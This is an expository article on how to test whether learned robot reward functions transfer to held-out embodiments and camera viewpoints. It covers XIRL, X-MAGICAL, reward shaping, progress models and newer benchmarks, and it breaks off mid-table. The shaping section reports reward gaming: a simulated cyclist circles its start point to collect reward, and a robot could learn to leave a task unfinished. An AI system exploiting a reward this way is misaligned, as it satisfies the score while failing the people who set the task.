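# Testing whether a learned reward transfers to new robot embodiments and camera positions

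## What a learned reward is and what its transfer would mean

In robot learning, a reward function is a rule that scores an observation of a robot at work, with higher numbers for better performance on the task. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but a learned reward is fitted by an algorithm to data, often videos of people or robots doing the task. Researchers hope that the fitted function describes the task and not the performer, so that a reward fitted to videos of human hands could also train a robot arm filmed by a camera in a new position. Each reward has to be tested for this, and the testing is difficult because a function can give sensible numbers for a new robot for reasons that have little to do with the task.

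A robot arm that has to put five pens into a cup needs a policy, a rule that chooses its next action (here, a set of motor commands) based on the current camera image and joint readings. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, the reward function scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total score rises over many attempts. Theorists write the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of states s, actions a, the dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another), a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

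The simplest reward for the pens is 1 at the end if all five are in the cup and 0 otherwise. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a terminal reward doesn't show whether an action along the way helped, did nothing or undid earlier work. In a simulator, an engineer can give more detailed feedback by computing a score from the exact positions of the pens. A score computed from the true task state is called the ground-truth reward. Outside the simulator, those positions are usually noisy or unavailable, so a robot that needs guidance at every step needs a reward that can be computed from camera images.

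### Why learn the reward from video

The most common way to teach a robot by example is to have a person steer it by remote control, then train it to imitate the recorded commands. Zakka and Zeng (2022), in *Robot See, Robot Do*, point out that this takes special hardware and limits who can demonstrate a task and where. A demonstration video, which is a plain recording of someone doing the task, is far cheaper. It shows how the scene changes but does not record the actions that changed it.

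Even a complete record of those actions might be useless to the learner, because its embodiment differs. An embodiment is an agent's physical form: its shape, joints, end-effector (the part that touches objects, such as a hand or gripper), dynamics and available actions. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for learning rewards across embodiments, uses the example of putting five pens in a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop up all five and put them in together, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. Their movements hardly match, but both end with the pens in the cup, so a reward that measures how close the scene is to that result could in principle work for either.

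In the same example, the gripper spends most of its time in scenes with one to four pens in the cup, which the scooping hand never produced. A reward fitted to the hand's videos therefore has to assign values to states that no demonstrator showed.

### Two common forms of learned reward

One common form measures distance to a goal image. An encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, places images in a feature space where, if training has gone well, images from similar stages of the task lie close together. Zakka and colleagues take the average embedding of the last frames of all demonstration videos as the goal g and define the reward as

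r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ(s) is the embedding of the current image and κ is a scaling constant, which they set from the average distance between first frames and the goal. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the goal at (4, 3) and the first frame at (0, 0). The squared distance is 16 + 9 = 25, and with κ = 25 the first frame scores −1. A later frame at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 9 and scores −0.36. A frame at the goal scores 0. No term in the formula refers to a body, so anyone can apply it to any robot. The body is in the image all the same, and only the encoder's training determines how much it moves the embedding.

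The other form is the progress model, which estimates how much of the task is complete, usually as a number between 0 and 1. *Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that works from a single demonstration. The user picks a few keyframes from the demonstration and assigns each a completion value, such as 0%, 25%, 70% and 100%. For a new image, the network computes a probability for each keyframe and outputs the average of the assigned values, weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.30 for the 25% keyframe and 0.70 for the 70% keyframe, the score is 0.30 × 25 + 0.70 × 70 = 56.5%.

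The user chooses the declared values. In a drawer-closing task, Liu and colleagues kept all images the same and changed only the declared value of the middle keyframe, from 20% to 60%. That frame's score moved from 20.3% to 59.9%. Neither number is the true one, because the meaning of "60% closed" depends on how much credit the user gives to reaching the drawer and how much to pushing it.

### Why raw values do not identify a reward

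The trouble with raw values goes beyond the choice of scale. A reward matters to reinforcement learning through the policy that earns the highest total, and many different rewards single out the same policy. Doubling every reward changes nothing about which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family of harmless changes, now known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state, and add to the reward of every step from s to s′ the quantity

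γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The old and new rewards then have the same optimal policies. After discounting, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so over a whole attempt only the potentials at the start and end remain. The start is fixed before the robot acts, and the potential of a final state is zero by convention, so the robot's actions cannot change the total that shaping adds.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the proof, gives a small example without discounting. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for every move forward along the row. The engineer could instead use a potential of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the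 goal, which also adds 3 for each move forward along the row but subtracts 3 for each move back. The totals are as follows.

| Route | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step forward, one back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Each further step forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, moving back and forth earns points, so the best plan is never to arrive. With the potential, every route to the goal gains the same 9 points, so the straight one stays best. The failure also occurs outside toy problems. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The cyclist circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Ng and colleagues also proved that, if nothing more is known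 about the environment, potential-based shaping is the only safe addition to the reward, because any other can make a worse policy score highest.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards are compatible with various kinds of data and found that ambiguity often remains even with unlimited data. If two rewards produce the same expert behaviour, that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. A frame can therefore score −0.36 under one reward and 0.565 under another without either reward being wrong, and a tester learns little from the difference between the scores. The distance measure in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) addresses this by converting both rewards to a standard form that removes shaping, then computing their correlation, which ignores scale.

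How a robot uses a score also matters. If the reward at every step is the raw output of a progress model, a robot that hovers at 90% receives 0.9 per step for as long as the attempt lasts. Liu and colleagues propose using the score as a potential and adding a bonus on completion. With γ = 0.99, the potential then gives a reward of 0.095 for a rise from 0.40 to 0.50, −0.005 for standing still at 0.50, and −0.302 for a fall from 0.50 to 0.20. The 1999 theorem doesn't make this safe by itself, because it guarantees only that adding the potential won't change which behavior is optimal under the remaining reward. Here the remaining reward is the bonus, which the robot receives when the same model's score crosses a threshold, so if the model scores an unfinished task above that threshold, the robot learns to leave the task unfinished.

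### Transfer of a reward and transfer of a policy

Transferring a policy means running the old controller on the new robot. This often doesn't work across embodiments, because a policy that outputs commands for seven joints cannot control a hand with twenty. Policy transfer is fragile even when the robot stays the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which covers methods that infer a reward from behaviour, notes that a slight change in the environment's noise can make a learned policy unusable while the reward stays valid.

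Transferring a reward means keeping only the scoring function and letting the new robot find its own way to score well. The robot needs a new round of trial and error, but it doesn't have to copy the demonstrators' method. For example, the gripper can carry pens one at a time even though every demonstrator scooped them.

A 2018 definition by Fu and colleagues, used in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes this idea exact. It calls a learned reward perfectly disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the ground-truth reward under every dynamics in a given set. Since perfect disentanglement is rare, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use a graded measure in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They take the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, score it by the true reward, and subtract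 that score from the best attainable. If the best gripper policy gets 4.8 pens into the cup on average and the policy from the learned reward gets 4.1, the shortfall is 0.7 pens. The largest shortfall over all the dynamics in the set measures how badly transfer can fail. This measure uses the learned reward only to choose the policy, so it avoids the problem of shaping and scale.

A learned reward may not transfer well. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many rewards explain the same expert, and that it is unclear whether the one an algorithm recovers will suit new dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of methods, there is no guarantee that it will. Transfer to a new robot is also harder than the setting Villin and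 colleagues study, where the environments share the same states and actions, differ only in dynamics, and the learner knows the state exactly. A new embodiment can change the actions too, and a reward learned from video depends on inferring the state from images of a body that was not in its training data.

### Four claims about transfer

People who report that a reward transfers may mean any of four things, and each takes more evidence than the one before.

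The most modest claim is that the reward ranks successes above failures, and later stages of a success above earlier ones, in recordings of a new embodiment. Liu and colleagues took four keyframes from one video of a human hand placing a cucumber in a crate and scored three robot recordings against them. A successful recording of a gripper ended at 97.6%, and one of a five-fingered robot hand ended at 90.1%. In a failed attempt, the robot hand reached 42.3% while holding the cucumber and fell to 1.1% after dropping it. These scores are in the right order, but they cover only three recordings of one task and were not used to train a robot.

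A reward may also transfer by keeping the same value when only the camera moves. This requires equal scores, whereas ranking requires only the right order. Raw values can be compared here because the same function scores the same moment from each view. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains that equal scores are hard to get because progress is a property of the task's state, but the evidence for it depends on the viewpoint. From the front, a cube on top of another can look much like a cube behind it. The paper measures this effect as the standard deviation of scores from different cameras for the same state. In a simulated cube-picking task, with scores from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was between 0.041 and 0.057 for a progress model fine-tuned on ordinary images, and between 0.034 and 0.048 when the model also received the camera's geometry. Tu and colleagues had not yet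 trained a policy on these scores, so their results don't show whether steadier scores improve learning.

The next claim is that the reward can train a new policy on the new embodiment. To test this, the experimenter freezes the reward, trains a policy from scratch and evaluates the result with the ground-truth reward. Good scores on recordings aren't enough to establish the claim, because a policy in training reaches states that no recording contains and learns whatever the reward scores highly there, even if the score is wrong. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding for their encoder, which was trained only on videos of successes. Successful training doesn't prove correct ranking either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate progress model may still be unsuitable for control.

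The strongest claim is that the reward works because it represents the task, not a cue that accompanied the task in training. Elapsed time is one such cue. It rises with completion in videos of successful attempts, so a model can fit those videos well by tracking time. Liu and colleagues show a robot that lifts a fork and then drops it outside the box, which brings true progress back to zero. Their model's score fell to 3%, while the score of Robometer, an earlier progress model trained partly on time-based labels, climbed to 71%. Backgrounds, lighting and goal markers can also be such cues. If the cue is still present in the test scene, a reward that depends on it may rank recordings correctly and even train a competent policy. To find out whether the reward depends on the task or the cue, an experimenter has to separate the two and check which one the score follows.

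## Holding out a robot embodiment

The most direct way to test whether a reward works for a new body is to leave that body out of the reward's training data. An experimenter collects videos of several embodiments doing the same task, removes every video of one of them, fits a reward to the rest and freezes it. The experimenter then trains the removed embodiment on the task from scratch, using only the frozen reward, and measures its performance with the ground-truth reward. The leave-one-embodiment-out test repeats this for each embodiment. Zakka and colleagues introduced this protocol in 2021, along with the reward-learning method XIRL and X-MAGICAL, a set of simulated agents for running the test.

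### How XIRL lines up videos of different agents

XIRL's reward is a scaled distance to a goal embedding, so its quality depends on the encoder φ. The encoder should place an image of a gripper halfway through the task near an image of a stick at the same stage, even though nobody has labelled which frames correspond. Zakka and colleagues train it with temporal cycle-consistency, a technique from earlier research on video. Training takes a frame from one video, finds its closest match in another, and then finds that match's closest frame in the first video. If the encoder has aligned the two videos well, this is the original frame.

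Take two videos, A and B, and write a_t for the embedding of frame t of A and b_k for the embedding of frame k of B. The outward trip computes a soft nearest neighbour, an average of all the embeddings in B that gives more weight to those closer to a_t:

α_k = exp(−‖a_t − b_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖a_t − b_j‖²)

ã = Σ_k α_k b_k

The average is there for a practical reason. An ordinary nearest neighbour would jump from one frame to another as the encoder changed, while the average moves smoothly, which training by gradients requires. The return trip compares ã with every frame of A and turns the distances into probabilities:

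β_k = exp(−‖ã − a_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖ã − a_j‖²)

The expected frame number on return is μ = Σ_k β_k k, and the loss for this frame is the squared error, (μ − t)². Training adjusts the encoder to lower the average loss over many frames and pairs of videos.

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers and that A, a video of a stick, has three frames, numbered 0 to 2, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4. We start from the middle frame, so t = 1. If B, a video of a gripper, has four frames with embeddings 0, 1, 3 and 4, the soft nearest neighbour is 2. Matching that back to A gives μ = 1, so the loss is 0. Now suppose that the encoder handles the gripper badly and gives B's frames the embeddings 0, 4, 4 and 4. All four are equally far from 2, so the soft nearest neighbour is their plain average, 3. That is halfway between the embeddings of A's frames 1 and 2, so μ is about 1.5 and the loss is about 0.25.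 Training would then push the encoder to give the middle frames of the gripper video different embeddings from the last frame.

These formulas don't include the agents' speed or identity, so the videos can have different lengths, and Zakka and colleagues can pool them without labeling which agent each one shows. They do assume that any two videos of the task have corresponding stages. The correspondence is clearest at the beginning and end. It is less clear in the middle, where a gripper may have delivered one block out of three while a long stick is still pushing all three together. No frame of the stick's video truly matches the gripper's frame, so the encoder has to pair it with another frame, such as one where the blocks have travelled a similar distance on average.

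After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder and use it in the distance-to-goal reward. In a leave-one-embodiment-out test, the encoder, the goal embedding g and the scaling constant κ must all come from the remaining embodiments, so that no image of the held-out agent at the goal enters the reward. The held-out agent's results should also not influence settings, such as when to stop training the encoder.

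### The X-MAGICAL benchmark

X-MAGICAL extends MAGICAL, an earlier benchmark for imitation learning. Its task is a two-dimensional version of sweeping a floor, in which an agent pushes three blocks into a pink zone at the top of the workspace. Each attempt starts with the blocks at random positions along a horizontal line and the agent somewhere below them. The ground-truth reward is the fraction of blocks in the zone.

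Three of the agents are sticks that differ only in length. They move forward and back and rotate. The fourth, the gripper, has a round body with two arms that it can also open and close. One overhead camera captures the whole workspace, but only the reward uses its images. The policy receives a list of positions and angles instead.

To produce the demonstrations, Zakka and colleagues trained a policy for each agent on the ground-truth reward. They ran these policies and kept 1,000 successful attempts per agent. The demonstrations differ greatly in length.

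| Held-out agent | Length of its demonstrations in steps (mean ± standard deviation) | Relation to the three training agents |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 ± 28.5 | Longer than any training stick |
| Medium stick | 59.9 ± 27.9 | Between two training sticks |
| Short stick | 81.7 ± 35.0 | Shorter than any training stick |
| Gripper | 110.8 ± 39.8 | New shape and an extra action |

The long stick can sweep all three blocks at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. The gripper also travels over much more of the workspace. By step 48, the average long-stick demonstration has finished and the average gripper demonstration is less than halfway through, so a method that matches frames by their time in the video would pair the wrong ones.

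Zakka and colleagues limit the long stick to 50 steps per attempt and the other agents to 100, yet the average gripper demonstration lasts 110.8 steps. A policy that worked at the demonstrators' pace would often run out of time. The step limit in the code needs care in a rerun, because it can affect the success rate as much as the reward does.

### What the learning curves showed

Zakka and colleagues ran the test four times, holding out each agent once. They report the results as learning curves, which plot task performance against the amount of training. Each curve is an average over five training runs with different random seeds, with 50 evaluation episodes per measurement. The shaded bands show half a standard deviation on either side, so they are narrower than the usual bands of one full standard deviation.

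The held-out agents learned markedly better with XIRL's reward than with three other learned rewards. The first came from a classifier trained to distinguish final frames from earlier ones. It gives little guidance far from the goal because every earlier frame counts equally as a negative example. The second, the time-contrastive network (TCN), learns by comparing nearby and distant frames within a single video and never compares two agents directly. The third, LIFS, does compare agents but matches their frames by time, which assumes that they all work at the same rate. These results fit the explanation that XIRL benefits from comparing different bodies without matching frames by time, but they don't prove it, since the methods also differ in other ways.

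Zakka and colleagues also compared XIRL with training on the ground-truth reward. Across the agents, XIRL needed no more training steps than the ground-truth reward, whether or not the encoder had seen the learner's embodiment. The learned reward can beat the true one because it gives guidance more often. The ground-truth reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, so an agent that moves at random may go a long time without any signal. XIRL's reward changes with every movement that alters the embedding. Matching a sparse reward is good evidence that the learned reward is useful for training, but weaker evidence that it is accurate. A hand-written reward based on the distance between the blocks and the zone would have been harder to beat.

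A same-embodiment reward, fitted to data that include the learner's own embodiment, is a better reference for measuring transfer. The drop from its curve to the held-out curve shows how much performance is lost when that embodiment is left out of the data. Zakka and colleagues trained such rewards for all four agents, but they plotted the two settings separately and gave no table of final scores, so readers have to estimate the drop by eye.

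Zakka and colleagues also tested a larger gap, between humans and a robot arm. They trained an encoder on real videos of people pushing an object, then used its reward to teach a simulated Sawyer arm the same task. The arm learned in fewer steps than with the sparse reward alone or with RLV, an earlier method that needs people to label matching pairs of human and robot frames. The comparison with RLV is loose because its results were copied from the RLV paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

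The real-world evidence is only qualitative. Zakka and colleagues filmed X-REAL, a set of 93 videos in which people move five pens into one cup and then into another. The nine embodiments are three ways of using bare hands and six tools, including tweezers, kitchen tongs and the claws of a lobster costume. Average completion times range from 10.8 seconds for a five-fingered hand to 38.1 seconds for a pair of clamps. The encoder trained on all nine embodiments, so none was held out, although the example videos came from a separate validation set. The rewards in those examples look sensible. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the final reward was about half that of a completed attempt, and when a grabber tool dropped the pens outside the second cup, the reward was low. Nobody trained a policy on these rewards. X-REAL therefore supports the claim that the reward can rank recordings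 of familiar embodiments, and the evidence for new ones comes from the simulated agents and the pushing task.

### Which embodiment to hold out

The four tests in the table differ greatly in difficulty. The medium stick requires only interpolation, because the encoder has seen both a shorter and a longer stick, and a reward could score it correctly by treating it as a slightly odd version of either. The gripper requires extrapolation, because its shape is outside the range of the sticks and it has an action that none of them has. The long and short sticks also fall outside the training range when held out, but only in length. An average over all four agents would hide these differences, so a tester should report each result separately.

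Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *AnyBody*, built a benchmark around this distinction. For interpolation, they train on ten versions of the Panda robot arm with altered link sizes and test on the original. For extrapolation, they train on nine arms of various designs and test on WidowX, an arm with a different structure. In a third case, composition, the test robot combines familiar parts in a new way, such as a known arm with a known tool that the arm never carried in training. To check the difficulty of each split, they describe every robot as a list of numbers for its links and joints and compute the cosine similarity between test and training robots, where 1 means the lists are proportional. The similarity is 0.76 to 0.80 for interpolation, 0.47 to 0.49 for composition and 0.42 to 0.45 for extrapolation, so by this measure a new combination of known parts differs from the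 training robots almost as much as a new design does.

The policies in *AnyBody* were trained on the ground-truth reward and mostly failed to extrapolate. When policies trained on many arms had to push a block with an unseen arm, their success rate was essentially 0%. This is little evidence about whether rewards transfer, because a policy has to produce the right joint movements for the new arm, while a reward only has to score the outcome. The same splits would work just as well for testing a reward.

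For a reward that sees images, a similarity measure based on links and joints may be the wrong one. *XEWorld* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied world models, which predict the next frames of a video from a robot's actions. It measured the distance between robots by the space their arms can reach and by their appearance. Two of the held-out robots, Franka and Piper, are similarly far from the training robots in reach (0.082 and 0.074), but Franka looks about twice as different (0.107 against 0.052). With the most effective form of action input, the prediction error was 0.180 for Franka and 0.097 for Piper. Over the whole set of robots, error closely followed differences in appearance and had only a weak, unstable relation to differences in reach. The set contains only five robots, and predicting a video is a different task from scoring one. Still, a learned reward has to interpret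 the same kind of image, so a tester should report how different the held-out robot looks as well as how differently it moves.

For each task and starting condition, Chen and colleagues also render the same scene with all five robots, keeping the objects, lighting and camera identical, so any difference in results must come from the robot. Someone testing a learned reward could score these matched images. If the scores differ while the task state is the same, the robot's body is affecting the reward.

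A new embodiment tests transfer only if it changes how the agent solves the task, because the reward must then score situations that no demonstrator produced. Repainting a robot arm changes the images but not how the arm does the task, so it tests only whether the reward still works with a new colour. Stick length meets the condition because it determines how many blocks an agent can move at once. To check for such a change, an experimenter can list the task states that each embodiment passes through, such as the number of blocks in the zone over time, and see which are missing from the training videos.

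This check also shows that holding out the gripper is an easier test than it seems. The gripper often moves blocks one at a time, but so does the short stick, which remains in the training set. The training videos therefore include many scenes with one or two blocks in the zone, and mainly the gripper's appearance and its way of holding a block are new. Removing the short stick's videos as well, or training on the long stick alone, would make more of the gripper's intermediate states new to the encoder.

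### Later studies on X-MAGICAL

Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, came close to that harder design. They trained each learner on demonstrations from a single other agent instead of pooling three demonstrators. They focused on the gripper and the long stick, which they considered the most distinct pair, and trained each on the other's demonstrations. Over six seeds, their method, UDIL, scored close to the maximum for both learners and beat a version of XIRL adapted to the same data. It also beat the adapted XIRL in every other pairing they tried with these two learners.

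XIRL's encoder works from images, but UDIL and the adapted XIRL received X-MAGICAL's list of 16 numbers. Four of these give the agent's position and orientation. The other twelve give each block's two coordinates, its distance from the agent and its distance from the zone. UDIL keeps the numbers that best distinguish real steps in the demonstrations from fake steps, which are made by pairing two demonstrated states at random. On X-MAGICAL, it kept the nine numbers that give the blocks' coordinates and their distances from the zone, and dropped everything about the agent. The reward was then the distance to the average final state, measured on these nine numbers only.

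This neatly shows that a method can find the task without being told what it is. But the list already separates the blocks from the agent, so UDIL can remove the body by deleting seven numbers. That isn't possible with an image, where the body and the blocks share the same pixels. The adapted XIRL kept all 16 numbers, including those about the agent, and worked without the images it was designed for. Franzmeyer and colleagues also doubled the training time because learning had not levelled off. Their result therefore supports the view that the agent's own state is a distraction when only one demonstrator is available, but it shouldn't count as evidence that UDIL's reward transfers better from video.

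The choice of embodiments also matters because, when bodies are very different, it can be unclear what the learner should copy. A humanoid imitating a cheetah might crawl like one or walk in the same direction. Sweeping avoids this problem because all four agents can reach the same result, and the ground-truth reward measures only that result.

Other studies have used the same four agents. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) adds a second, more varied version of the environment, and *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) includes poor demonstrations. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, use X-MAGICAL to test a different kind of transfer. They learn visual features from videos of other embodiments and then train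 the new agent with a reward for the task. Because the videos do not have to supply the reward, a good result shows only that the features speed up learning.

### Newer and harder benchmarks

X-MAGICAL is a small 2D world with one task, and robotics has advanced a lot since 2021. But as of December 2026, there seems to be no harder simulated benchmark for holding out a body, learning a reward from the others, and training a new policy on the held-out body.

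Most recent benchmarks with unseen bodies test policies, as *AnyBody* does. *RoboMorpher* (2026) introduces EmbodiBench, which has ten tabletop tasks for procedurally generated arms, and *OmniAct* (2026) reports a 63.0% success rate for its policy on unseen simulated robots. RoboCasa-X, from *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026), has more realistic scenes but gives the policy 50 demonstrations per task from the target robot, so the target is not fully held out. For rewards, *Robometer* (2026) examines how well its scores follow progress on unseen embodiments and how well they train policies, but it examines the two separately.

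The nearest thing to a successor is *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark of 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots. In simulation, the standard robot is an ARX and the held-out robot is a pair of UR5e arms. In the real world, the standard robot is an AgiBot Genie02 and the held-out robot is a two-armed ARX. The training demonstrations show only the standard robots. The 2,792 test recordings include failed attempts, recoveries from errors and tasks in which the robot returns to a scene that looks like an earlier one. These are much harder to judge than X-MAGICAL's videos, which show only successes. But the benchmark tests the rewards only on recordings and doesn't train a policy with them.

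Its results suggest that some abilities transfer more easily than others. Flora, a reward model that ranked first among models tested without any demonstration, scored a success above a failure in 90.0% of pairs on the standard robots and in 91.5% on the new ones. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at about 90%. On long tasks with recurring scenes, where a model has to remember what the robot has already done, the correlation between the scores and the order of the frames fell from 0.91 to 0.82 for Flora and from 0.90 to 0.78 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

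Prior training limits what these comparisons can prove. The models tested without demonstrations were already trained, some of them on many kinds of robot, so a robot that is new to the benchmark may have appeared in a model's training data. Liu, Du and colleagues link Flora's good transfer to the variety of embodiments in its training data. Parakh and colleagues raise the same problem with large robot policies, whose training data typically include the robots used to evaluate them. A tester can confirm that a robot was held out only by searching the model's training data, which is impossible when the developer keeps the data private.

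The recordings also differ between robots, since people operated each one separately by remote control. Of the 17 models tested without a demonstration, 13 were better at telling success from failure on the new robots than on the standard ones. For one of them, VLAC-8B, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 41% to 52%. An unfamiliar body is unlikely to help so many models, so the recordings of the new robots were probably easier to judge, which could hide a real loss from the change of body. Paired scenes like those in *XEWorld* would remove this doubt. A tester could build a harder version of X-MAGICAL by combining paired scenes with a split from *AnyBody* and training a policy on the frozen reward.

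Changing the robot can also change the camera positions. *RoboValue* records each attempt with one camera on the robot's head and two on its wrists, so a lower score on a new robot could come from the new body or from a change in camera positions. X-MAGICAL isolates the effect of changing the robot by keeping its overhead camera fixed, so its results don't show how moving the camera affects a reward.

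## Holding out a camera position

A reward that scores a familiar robot correctly may fail when the camera moves. To test this, an experimenter leaves some camera positions out of the training data and checks whether the frozen reward still works from them. This comparison can be cleaner than one between embodiments because several cameras can film the same attempt, whereas two robots never do a task in exactly the same way. Any consistent difference between the scores from different cameras must therefore come from the view.

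### What a camera shift changes

A camera's azimuth is its angle around the workspace, like a compass bearing, and its elevation is its angle above the table. Its distance and its field of view, the angle that the lens takes in, both affect how large objects look. Moving the camera closer enlarges near objects more than far ones, while narrowing the field of view enlarges everything in the frame equally. Moving the camera can also cause occlusion, where one object, often the robot's own arm, hides another.

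None of this changes the task, so a reward that measures progress should keep the same value. If o(s, c) is the image of task state s from camera c, the reward f should satisfy

f(o(s, c₁)) = f(o(s, c₂))

for any two cameras that show the relevant parts of the scene.

Transferring a learned reward to a held-out camera position is hard because the same movement looks different from different angles. For example, when a robot pushes a cube 10 cm across a table, a distant camera pointed at right angles to the cube's path shows the full 10 cm of sideways movement. A camera pointed 30° from the path shows 10 × sin 30° = 5 cm. A camera pointed along the path shows almost no sideways movement, only a change in the cube's apparent size. A reward that depends on how far objects move across the image would give the same push three different scores.

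Scores don't always need to match across cameras to train a policy. If the camera stays still and every attempt has the same length, adding 0.1 to every score from that camera raises each attempt's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Differences matter more when a score has to cross a threshold to trigger a bonus, or when the view changes during an attempt, as with a wrist-mounted camera. *MARVL* (2026) tests an extreme case by switching cameras at random every five steps along an ideal trajectory. The unmodified reward, from a model that relates images to text, fluctuated sharply, while the reward from a fine-tuned encoder stayed consistent. A policy trained on the fluctuating scores would receive rewards and penalties unrelated to its actions.

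Occlusion limits how well any reward can work, because an image in which the arm hides the cube may not show enough to judge the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether each view showed enough. Over a third of the single views gave only partial or insufficient evidence. When they scored the same moments from a sufficient view and a poorer one, nearly every reward model did worse with the poorer view, and none could report that evidence was missing. Occlusion probably also explains a result in *ROVER* (2025), where several methods estimated progress better from a wrist camera than from fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot. A tester should label views in the same way and report results from the sufficient ones separately, because a high error from a new camera may only mean that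 the cube was out of sight.

### How to run the test

In a simulator, the experimenter saves the states of one execution and renders them from every camera. With real robots, synchronised cameras have to film the execution. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses 13 cameras at the same elevation, one every 10° of azimuth from −60° to 60°, so the views differ only in azimuth. This layout would also suit testing rewards. The experimenter can then add cameras that vary the elevation, distance and field of view one at a time.

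All views of an execution must go into the same set, whether training, validation or test. If the training set contains the front view of an execution and the test set contains the side view, the reward might score the side view accurately because the arrangement of objects is familiar. The test would then be a poor measure of how well the reward scores new executions filmed from the side.

The experimenter then groups the test cameras by their distance from the training range. If the training azimuths run from −90° to 90°, a camera at 95° is 5° outside and one at 150° is 60° outside.

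Each group needs two measurements. The first is the error, usually the mean absolute difference between the predicted progress ŷ and the true progress y. The second is the cross-view spread, which is the standard deviation of the scores that different cameras give to the same state, averaged over states and executions. For one state filmed by V cameras, with ȳ as their mean score, the two are related by

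(1/V) Σ_v (ŷ_v − y)² = (ȳ − y)² + (1/V) Σ_v (ŷ_v − ȳ)².

The left side is the mean squared error. The first term on the right is the error all the cameras share, and the second is the square of the spread. If the true progress is 0.7 and three cameras give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the shared part is 0.040 and the spread contributes about 0.007. Most of the error would remain even if all three cameras gave 0.5.

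A small spread across cameras does not show that a reward is useful. A constant score of 0.5 has zero spread but contains no information about the task. A score based only on elapsed time also has zero spread, because synchronised frames share the same time. Its error can be small too in videos of steady successes, so the test recordings should include pauses, setbacks and failures. Shrinking all scores towards 0.5 reduces the spread without improving the reward. A tester can correct for this by dividing the spread by the difference between the average scores at the start and at completion.

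Near-constant outputs also occur in practice. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave models a demonstration and a single image, taken from either the demonstration's camera or a different one, and asked how much of the task was complete. Many models' answers clustered at 0%, at 100%, near 50% or around a few other values. One small model, Intern3.5-VL-4B, had almost the same error in both camera conditions (44.4 and 43.5 on a normalised scale), but only because it was poor at both. GPT-5 was much more accurate, although its error rose from 14.6 to 20.5 when the camera changed. The rank correlation between its scores and true progress stayed at 89.4 out of 100, so the scores were still mostly in the right order even though their values had shifted.

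Some reward models produce different outputs when run twice on the same input, so the tester should measure this variation first. Liang and colleagues did so and found that swapping the main camera for another changed the predicted direction of progress more often than a rerun did. If a model can decline to answer, the tester should also report how often it declines, since refusing difficult views can lower the average error. The best model in *ProgressLM* wrongly refused 0.1% of answerable images from the demonstration's camera and 11.7% from other cameras.

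### AnyviewMeter's 17 cameras

AnyviewMeter, which Tu and colleagues published in September 2026, follows most of this procedure. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Robometer, the general-purpose progress model, for each of four simulated tasks: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking cubes and inserting a peg from the side. Each task had 600 executions, of which 360 were successes, 120 included a recovery from an error and 120 were failures. Tu and colleagues used 420 for training, 60 for validation and 120 for testing, and kept all views of an execution in the same split.

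The training cameras covered azimuths from −90° to 90° and elevations from 5° to 50°. The test used 17 cameras: four at azimuths within the training range, four at its edge, four farther out, four with narrower fields of view (26° to 32°) and one in a fixed standard position. The edge and far cameras were 1° to 61° outside the training range.

The table gives the mean absolute error, on a progress scale from 0 to 1, when the model receives images from one camera at a time. "Fine-tuned" means the model trained on ordinary colour images without information about the camera's position.

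| Task | Robometer version | Seen azimuths | Edge azimuths | Far azimuths | Changed field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | Original | 0.2024 | 0.2038 | 0.1939 | 0.2159 |
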